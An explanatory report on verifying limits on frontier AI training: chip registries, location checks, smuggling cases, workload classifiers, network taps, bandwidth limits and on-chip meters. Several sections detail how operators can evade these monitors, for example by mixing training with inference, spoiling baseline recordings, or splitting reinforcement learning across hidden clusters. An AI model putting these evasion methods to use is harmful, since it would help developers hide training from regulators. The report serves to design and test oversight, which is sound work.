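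On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. The method works less well in places that don't publish permits and for sites below 100 megawatts. It also works less well for Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Even when the researchers measure a site well, they often don't know who uses the computers in it.

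Hiding a very large site still looks difficult. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and satellites photograph them throughout. Companies also pay for information about data center construction. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a model of it.

### A run over the threshold inside a known building

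Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three US state laws, in 90 days on Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilization. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips together must perform 1.29 × 10^19 FLOP a second. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14:

1.29 × 10^19 ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 32,500 chips

Each chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so the run draws about 42 megawatts in total. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data center in operation, had 946 megawatts of IT power. The same run would draw less power on the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers, which are a generation or two newer and common in 2026.

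| | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip, in FLOP a second | 9.9 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Chips needed | 32,500 | 12,900 |
| Server power | 42 MW | 24 MW |
| Server power as a share of Colossus 2 | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| IT power, with networking and storage | 48 MW | 27 MW |

These speeds are for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, on which both chips are about twice as fast, so the run may need only about half the chips and power.

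Finding a data center therefore does not reveal a breach inside it. The location of Colossus 2 is well known, but an undeclared run on a twentieth of its chips would not change how it looks from above. Better measurements of the site wouldn't help much either. If the estimate of 946 megawatts were too high by a factor of 1.4, the true figure would be about 676 megawatts, and the difference of 270 megawatts is more than five times what the run on H100s needs. The run also takes up a smaller share of the largest site each year, since the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

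A developer could also use a smaller building. A data center's total power is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so a site for 32,500 H100s would need roughly 62 megawatts. Epoch AI expects to miss some data centers in that range. The site would cost about $1.8 billion at Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required the locations of large clusters to be reported, would not have covered it, because 32,500 H100s have only about a third of the order's threshold for peak speed.

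A data center much smaller than the largest ones can still support a large training run. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 held only the Blackwell chips in the table, 7% would equal about 32,000 of them, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over five weeks.

With a list of large sites, inspectors would know where to go, but they would still have to find out what the chips there are doing.

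### A registry of chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to make several data centers work as one. But very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, so an authority could begin its records at a handful of factories.

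A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. The maker would report every sale and the buyer would confirm it. Anyone who later resold, moved or scrapped a chip would have to report it. The authority could then compare the number of chips sold with the number registered or scrapped. If makers had sold a million chips in a country, and owners had registered 960,000 and proved that they scrapped another 10,000, then 30,000 would be missing. That is only 3% of the total, but it is almost enough for the 90-day run on H100s. The authority could rule out a hidden run of that size only if the registry were very nearly complete.

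The records can also name the wrong buyer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* covers allegations that Huawei, which US rules bar from buying such chips, obtained them through front companies. One such case came to light in October 2024, after the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, whose sales records had shown a different customer.

For chips already in use, Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners declare their chips, inspectors count them, and security cameras then monitor whether any leave the building. Inspectors could start immediately with existing technology if they have the owner's permission or legal authority to enter. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of the chips on a site's list are missing and an inspector looks for 60 serial numbers chosen at random from it, the chance of finding at least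 one missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Satellite navigation is impractical inside a data center, as Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* points out, but a trusted server can measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so the server knows which chip answered.

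Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds, round trip, it is at most 200 kilometers away. If someone has moved it to Shenzhen in China, about 2,500 kilometers away, the answer will take at least 25 milliseconds. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

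Verifying the location of AI chips would take little equipment. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that fewer than 500 servers could locate chips accurately around the world. It also reports that Nvidia could add location verification through a firmware update, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the technology, gives about 50 miles. Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

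The secret key is the main weakness. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts it from the chip could fake the chip's location, so the chips probably need better protection against tampering. A smuggler can also leave a chip disconnected so that the authority can't locate it. The authority could still treat the missed check as a reason to inspect, and with a registry it would know which owner to ask.

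Nvidia introduced a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) outside the United States, but it has not given a start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number Colossus 2 could power if it used only Blackwells. Its signed reports work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. According to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026), Nvidia will also send inspectors to customers' sites.

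### The US bill on chip location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced chips exported from the United States. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Representative Bill Foster had also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The draft of the act that CSIS examined has no such provision and does not cover consumer hardware.

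In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but its announcement about neoclouds two and a half weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

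Support for the Chip Security Act grew in November after reports about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of one of its customers in Singapore (The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026)). On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, but as of December 4 it had not.

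*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Department of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". The bill would let the department choose between signal-based location checks and weaker options such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reasonably objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by coming at short notice.

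The bill would also do little to enforce a training rule inside the United States, because it applies to chips exported or transferred abroad.

A location check can't show who is using a chip either. In November 2026, the Department of Commerce therefore issued a rule on remote access that requires overseas data centers to get a license before supplying China-based companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance (Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). An H100 counts for about 15,840 points (its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by 16 bits), so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilization, these chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The limit is strict, but an authority can detect a breach only through the data center's customer records.

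### Smuggled chips as a test of tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling is the best available evidence of how well authorities can track chips that someone wants to hide. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

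Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024. Their central estimate was 140,000, more than four times the number in the H100 example. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Chinese companies obtained more than $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in three months. At $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, $1 billion would buy 25,000 chips.

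Some of the known chip smuggling cases began with paperwork. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people who ran a small California company with shipping H100s and other chips to China. Export records listed at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. But the California company had received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one of $1 million, and apparently none from the supposed recipients.

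In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. According to prosecutors, workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Investigators traced payments back to China. In February 2025, Singapore authorities charged three men with fraud over servers sent on to Malaysia. That investigation began with an anonymous tip.

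In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men with diverting servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers for auditors to see while the real ones were in China. If so, an inspector who only counted boxes and labels would have found nothing wrong. To catch this, an inspector has to pick machines at random, switch them on and have the chips identify themselves with their secret keys.

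Inspections can also be obstructed. Nvidia met obstruction when it tried to check some shipments, and it is now investigating whether Megaspeed, the customer in Singapore, or its affiliates smuggled chips. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof, and the Justice Department is running its own investigation, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

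The smugglers who end up in court are probably the careless ones, so court cases are weak evidence of how often smuggling succeeds. At $30,000 per chip, the central estimate for 2024 would put the value of that year's smuggled chips at over $4 billion, many times the value in the Texas case. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the agency responsible for export controls is very short of resources. A better-funded agency with a registry would presumably catch more smugglers.

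A training rule would be harder to enforce in one respect. Smugglers have to move goods across a border under false descriptions and get paid for it, whereas a developer that fails to declare a training run may own its chips legally and keep them at their registered location.

### What is known about DeepSeek's chips

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became the best-known subject of smuggling allegations after it released powerful models in December 2024 and January 2025. In its own papers, DeepSeek describes a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, an older type, and says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2.79 million chip-hours. Nvidia had designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the first export controls. The United States banned the sale of H800s to China in October 2023.

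Outsiders can check whether the training figures fit together. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At peak speed, 2.79 million chip-hours would provide about 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the implied utilization is 33%, which is ordinary. DeepSeek could therefore have trained V3 on the chips it named, and the run was well below the EU's threshold. The calculation doesn't rule out that DeepSeek had other chips.

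SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including types that Nvidia could legally sell in China at the time. In June 2025, a US official told Reuters that the company had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies to get around US export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026, another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The official declined to say how the government knew.

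DeepSeek's use of H800s is well established, because the company described it in detail and the numbers are consistent. The claims about H100s and Blackwells rest on statements by unnamed officials, who may have good intelligence but have not published it. Although few AI companies have attracted as much attention from the US government, there is still no verified public count of DeepSeek's chips.

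### Looking for a run spread over many sites

A developer can spread training over many small sites, although this costs more than using one large site. Satellite images are of little use for detecting such a run, so an authority would have to rely on chip records, payment records and inspections.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has proposed an agreement that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory that AI chips use, the amount in 16 H100s. A threshold for computing power alone would miss clusters whose chips are slow but have plenty of memory.

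MIRI calculates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. These numbers are rough, because they come from a simulation that extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. It does seem right that the limit would raise both, and adding memory to the definition would be almost no burden for a regulator. The low limit is more of a burden, because many universities and small companies would have to register. A country that only wanted to enforce notification of runs above 10^26 FLOP could set that limit higher, but a hidden run would then need fewer sites.

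An advantage of chip tracking is that it doesn't depend on how a developer arranges its hardware. If 32,500 chips are missing from a registry, they are unaccounted for whether they are in one building or 2,000. MIRI therefore proposes that governments find and start tracking a very large share of existing chips on the day an agreement begins, so that few remain for a secret network.

Investigators can also trace the money. At $40,000 a chip, 32,500 H100s cost $1.3 billion before any rent or electricity. A developer could divide the purchases among many companies, but bank records and registers of company owners might still show that one investor owned or funded dozens of small firms that all bought servers in the same few months. The California smuggling case relied on a simpler version of this check, which compared the names on the shipping records with the names on the payments.

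Challenge inspections, the arms control term for inspections made on suspicion, could then show that the sites are connected. Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China could inspect a site at random or because they suspected it. Suppose a hidden training run needed 2,000 sites, and each had a 0.2% chance of discovery. If the discoveries were independent, inspectors would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one site (1 − 0.998^2000).

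Finding one site wouldn't prove much, since its owner could deny doing anything forbidden. Inspectors would need the power to examine its network traffic, trace who paid for the chips and question the technicians who maintained it. Any of those technicians might also report the operation unprompted. MIRI concludes that nobody could realistically keep a network of such sites secret. That is plausible under an agreement in which both governments count chips and admit each other's inspectors. Without a registry, an authority that found 16 unexplained H100s in a rented office could not easily tell whether thousands more were missing.

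## Checking what the chips in a known data center are doing

To enforce a training gate such as "no run above X without permission", an authority has to find out whether the chips in a known data center are training a model, running one for users, or doing something else.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four subgoals. An inspector would have to verify that:

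- declared uses are accurate, so that each model really came from the training run the developer describes;
- declared uses have the required properties, for example that a run stayed under a limit or that the finished model passed a test;
- known data centers contain no large undeclared use;
- nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rule.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips declares that 30,000 are training a model and 70,000 are serving customers. An inspector could confirm that the declared training run happened as described and stayed under the limit, yet miss a second run on 20,000 of the other chips. To find the second run, the inspector would need to compare all the chip-hours at the site with the uses the operator reports, which is called compute accounting. Registries and satellite images wouldn't reveal it, because they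 help only with hidden sites.

Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months. After reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts, they outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they had identified. But they expect that operators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

### The first full design

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the first full design for enforcing training rules through the chips themselves. It has four steps:

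1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intermediate points.
3. An inspector picks chips at random. For each snapshot on them, the developer has to produce a matching transcript, and the two sides check securely that retraining from the transcript would lead to those weights.
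4. Governments track chip sales so that the developer can't leave chips off the list.

A snapshot that matches no transcript is evidence of an undeclared run. The developer can submit both as digital fingerprints, so the inspector doesn't have to see the weights or the data.

With this design, an inspector could check not only whether training exceeded a compute threshold, but also what share of it was reinforcement learning or whether the data included code for cyberattacks. But Shavit left several technical problems open, and many chips already sold lacked the security features that the first step needs. Most methods researchers have tested since then work from outside the chip or use counters that chips already have.

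Random inspection is the part of the design that later proposals have kept. If a forbidden run has left traces on a share f of the chips, the probability that n random checks all miss it is

(1 − f)^n

If the run uses 5% of the site's chips, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding it; if it uses 1%, that takes 299 checks. These numbers hardly depend on how many chips the site has. The 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier would take up about 4.5% of Colossus 2 if it used H100s, so an inspector would need to check fewer than 70 chips there.

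The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which chips the inspector will pick, that the list of chips is complete, that nobody can erase the traces, and that checking a chip that took part always exposes the run. If checking such a chip exposes the run only half the time, the inspector needs 119 checks instead of 59. The operator can also reduce f by using fewer chips for longer, but this is slow. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 months on 1% of a site's 500,000 chips, if each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilization.

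### Telling training from other work

A chip training a model repeats the same cycle of calculations many thousands of times, so its power draw and memory use follow a different pattern from that of a chip serving users. A classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) can learn to recognize the training pattern in recordings of power draw and memory use.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It uses once-a-second readings from nine counters that Nvidia chips already have, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari built it with about 1,400 recorded runs on nine types of chip. It doesn't slow the chips down or read the weights or data. It wrongly labeled 3.06% of the other work as training, so a site with 1,000 non-training jobs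 might produce about 30 false alarms. A regulator could lower that number by setting a stricter cutoff, but the classifier would then miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to beat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they developed 20 families of disguises, such as padding a run with idle time or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and tested each on a classifier that had not been trained on it. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but detection fell below 90% for five of the families and to 43% for the hardest to detect. That disguise mixed a lot of ordinary inference with occasional training by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small set of added weights. Using it also slows the developer's training.

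The larger weakness is that the operator of a data center controls the software that reports the counters. A cloud provider can use the counters to monitor a customer, which would help it sort jobs, a step that Seferis and Fist's method for finding divided runs requires. But a regulator inspecting a company that runs its own data center would need counters that the company can't falsify. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores timing and memory measurements that might reveal how heavily a chip is working even when the inspector trusts neither the chip nor the server.

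An inspector can also attach an instrument that the operator doesn't control. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to a chip's power supply and made 1,610 recordings, including 680 of attempts at deception. According to Kimpson, who reviews their results, their classifier recognized training with 97% accuracy on model families absent from its training data. It detected only 48–88% of training mixed with inference, but a second test for individual weight updates raised this to at least 98%.

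Kimpson's own method needs no examples of cheating. The inspector records what the declared work looks like on the operator's chips and later flags anything that looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one Nvidia H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

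One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if the observed rate held across 32,500 chips, an inspector would get about 3,700 false alarms an hour, too many to investigate individually. The inspector could look for clusters of alarms instead, because a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips together. Nobody has tested that yet. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights and ran on a single chip, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector.

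An operator can also sabotage the method while the inspector is recording the declared work. In Kimpson's tests, adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half in total) to the 340 windows used to set the alarm level completely hid one kind of disguised run. The monitor still caught undisguised training more than 99% of the time, so an inspector who ran a simple test would have concluded that it was working. The inspector therefore has to control what runs on the chips during the recording, or check the recording by some other method.

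*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated classification as ready for use when the operator cooperates, but as needing more engineering when the operator cheats. That still seems about right. Classification is cheap and quick, and a positive result is a good reason to demand logs or visit the site. But the error rates are too high, and the tests too small, for a positive result to prove a breach by itself.

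### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Stronger evidence would come from repeating some of the work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that would make this possible. It would work as follows:

1. The device taps every data cable between the computers and the outside world and computes a fingerprint of everything that passes through.
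2. The inspector receives only the fingerprints, while the operator stores the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. Machines in the facility repeat the declared work, for example by giving the same question to the same model, and compare the result with the recorded one.

As with fingerprinted logs, the operator can't alter the data afterwards without being noticed. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting the misreporting, however much traffic there is.

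That 0.1% is a share of the records, not of the compute. A forbidden run could occupy a fifth of the chips and send almost nothing out of the building, so a tap at the edge would record very little. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device does not directly prevent a hidden run. It would make the results hard to get out, whether as a copy of the weights or as the model's answers. The device also changes the timing of messages and rewrites the spare fields in their headers, since an operator could otherwise hide data in either. An inspector would need additional taps on the cables between the servers to see the run itself.

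Re-running the work could cause false alarms, because AI chips don't always give exactly the same output twice, even with the same model and question. Honest work will fail the check if the inspector doesn't accept small differences, but if the inspector does, the operator may be able to hide information in them. The definition of a fingerprint could also cause false alarms. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* points out that "all network traffic" could mean whole packets or only their contents. A re-run could reproduce an answer exactly and still not match a fingerprint that included the packet's address and sequence number.

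Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. A working system would cost much more, because the operator has to store everything the device fingerprints and someone has to build and guard the secure facility. Amodo Design, a hardware firm, has built prototype taps. But of the 17 engineering tasks it thinks the whole approach requires, only four were active and six had not started, according to *Fides*, an open-source test version of such a tap.

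### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

An authority could also make large-scale training impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Developers train a large model by running many copies of it at once, each on its own group of chips. After each training step, the copies have to exchange and combine gradients, which specify how to change each weight. Copies that serve users work independently and exchange almost no data.

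Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much more data training sends than serving users does for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the gradients come to about 1.34 terabytes, and each copy of the model sends and receives that much at every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is roughly 270 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips serving users would produce at most about 720,000 tokens a second, or 1.4 megabytes a second, which is well over 100,000 times less.

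A test of limiting the bandwidth between servers used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training an 8-billion-weight model sent 2–3 gigabytes a second between them. Answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second, and generating images sent up to 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second would have allowed all the inference tested and slowed training drastically. The only false alarm to plan for was loading a model onto the chips, which briefly exceeds the limit. Data flows in only one direction during loading, so an inspector could make an exception for it.

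Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains separately and the servers combine their results only occasionally, in this case every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but their monitor still detected the training because each exchange caused a burst of 150–200 megabytes a second.

Better training methods could make a bandwidth limit less effective. At one megabyte a second, sending one full set of updates for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two weeks. If copies of the model exchanged updates every 500 steps, they would compute for 83 minutes and then wait more than two weeks, so training would be over 250 times slower. But if the developer could also compress the updates a hundredfold without harming the model, the wait would shrink to less than four hours and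 training would be only about four times slower. It is uncertain how well frontier models would learn this way, so the authority would have to review the limit as methods improve.

The limit can't stop training inside a group of chips. This is less of a problem for pre-training, because a group of 72 Blackwell chips at 40% utilization would need about 44 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. But the same group could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over five months, which is plenty for many kinds of post-training.

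A software version of the limit takes the least work of all these methods, perhaps a couple of weeks for an engineer. But it is trivial to fake because it runs on the operator's machines, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin say of their own prototype. They report that Amodo Design has built a limiter into networking hardware. An inspector could go further and have the fast cables between the groups removed, then check on later visits that nobody has put them back.

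### Logging on the chip itself

The chip itself would be the most direct source of evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three ways to build a meter into it. First, a chip maker could scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each deducting from a licensed allowance of computation. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Second, a separate "guarantee processor" could sit with the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor every instruction. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) works out this option in detail, including how to count the operations in a run that uses many chips. Third, a chip maker could adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. This option is the cheapest, but it is also the easiest to defeat because the counters were designed for finding software faults.

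Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop the first two options, and it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began now, that would be between 2032 and 2034. In the meantime, the adapted counters might be good enough for a domestic regulator, which can impose a large fine on a company caught tampering with them and send someone to look. Two rival governments can't do either to each other unless they agree to it.

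A count of operations also does not show whether a chip is training a model or serving users, because both involve the same kinds of operation. A busy cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP from customer traffic alone, so an authority that applied a training threshold to the count would accuse every large provider of exceeding it. The meter is more useful for checking compute accounting.

### Inference first, or permitted training directly

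Researchers disagreed in 2026 about what an inspector should learn to verify first. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification explains that most chips that run AI can also train it, so a government that bans large training runs needs a way to test the claim "I'm only using these chips for inference". The AI Futures Project included this kind of check in its plan for a slowdown by the United States and China, and Fides is an attempt to build such a check.

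Inference is easier to verify than training. The model stays the same, each answer depends only on that model and a fairly short input, and a facility can repeat a single answer with little computation. In training, every step changes the weights that the next step starts from. To repeat even a small part of a run, the facility needs the exact state of the model at that point, the data and the training code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

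*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that verifying the split between training and inference, or the total number of operations, isn't enough. The system it proposes would record enough evidence to identify each computation. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes the same system and says it could also check whether a company runs only approved models and uses them only for permitted purposes. The records could later support checks on training as well.

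Whether an inference-only check is enough depends on the rule. Under an international pause, nearly all large clusters would be limited to inference, so the check would cover most of what needs checking. Under a notice or permission rule, training stays legal. An inference-only check would not show how a company uses its compute for capabilities research (64% of the total in Dean and Larsen's example), where an undeclared run would most likely be. An authority enforcing such a rule needs to verify permitted training directly, at least at some sites. It could reduce the work by requiring developers to do all their large runs in a few designated clusters and restricting the rest to inference.

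### How reinforcement learning blurs the line

All these methods work best on pre-training, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, which can look much the same from the outside as serving customers. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that the effects of growing inference compute depend on whether companies use it to serve customers or for training inside the lab.

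A developer could exploit this by dividing the work between two clusters. A large cluster that inspectors have approved for inference would generate millions of attempts at programming problems, and a small hidden cluster would use the best of them to update the model. The approved cluster would never perform a training step, so a classifier would detect no training there. A bandwidth limit might not help either, because the attempts are ordinary text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that their limit may not work against reinforcement learning, which they did not test, or LoRA.

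*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests three countermeasures:

- The operator proves what more than 95% of the computation was for, which leaves less than 5% for generating attempts in secret.
- The operator wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, so that new versions of the model disappear before the cluster has fully loaded them.
- A secure facility re-runs enough of the output to leave less than 0.01% of it available for smuggling out the attempts.

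The article estimates that any one of these would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it, unless AI greatly speeds up their research. That exception matters because AI companies are trying to automate this kind of work.

The measures are also hard to carry out. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates, from experiments with H200 chips, that a wipe an inspector could verify would take about 24 hours on a GB200 server, mostly because its disks are slow. Without the disks it would take about 43 minutes, which is still far too long to repeat "every few minutes". And 5% of the largest site's hardware would be about enough for the 10^26 FLOP run described earlier.

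An inspector can block the simplest version of the scheme by checking that the approved cluster always runs the same weights. The attempts are useful for reinforcement learning only if they come from a recent version of the model, so the developer would have to keep loading new versions. But legitimate companies also update their models, and they would have to explain each update.

### Keeping a company's secrets during an inspection

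A company will resist an inspection that could reveal its model or its customers' messages to a competitor. The methods differ considerably in what they expose.

| Method | What the inspector receives | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters | Power, temperature and memory use, once a second | When the company trains, and on how many chips |
| Current probe | A detailed recording of the chip's current | Possibly the design of the model |
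| Bandwidth monitor | The amount of traffic between servers | Some information about the models in use |
| Taps and re-running | Fingerprints, and whether each re-run matched | Weights, code and customers' messages, if the secure facility fails |
| Snapshots on the chip | Fingerprints of weights and transcripts | Weights and training data, if the re-running is insecure |

A current probe could leak sensitive information. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which magnetic signals from a chip's power cable revealed a neural network's structure. An inspector could reduce the risk by keeping the raw recording on site and taking away only the classifier's result.

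The operator can check what a tap sends to the inspector. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests fitting the tap's output cable with a passive splitter, a piece of glass that sends part of the light to the operator. The operator can then see every bit the inspector receives and confirm that the output contains only fingerprints, so neither side has to trust a chip that the other has supplied.

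The secure facility is harder to get right because the inspector must trust its results and the operator must trust it to keep secrets. One option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see or change it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, finds the idea promising but doubts whether governments can accept its security assumptions. Anyone with physical access to the chip might be able to break into the sealed part. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think verification between countries could be possible within a few years. This would require specialized hardware and a data center both sides have checked. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about data without showing the data, would remove the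 need for such a facility, but MIRI treats them as a backup until the technology matures.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for any of this. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would get broad physical access to AI companies and could read their internal messages and work logs. This would probably detect more than any device in the table and could start much sooner. It would also show each country's inspectors nearly everything the other's companies know, which governments might accept only in an emergency. Secrecy is less of an obstacle within one country, where inspectors of banks and drug factories already see trade secrets and face penalties for revealing them.

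The same equipment could also help with tests at the deployment stage. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists things that recorded traffic could prove, including that an evaluator tested the real model and not a decoy. Such proof would have settled which model was behind Google's Deep Think in February.

### Limits on research

Some proposals would restrict both large training runs and research into better training methods, to prevent progress from building up during a delay. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how to verify limits on research and cites an analysis of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods using less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or about 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight H100s could perform in about four days.

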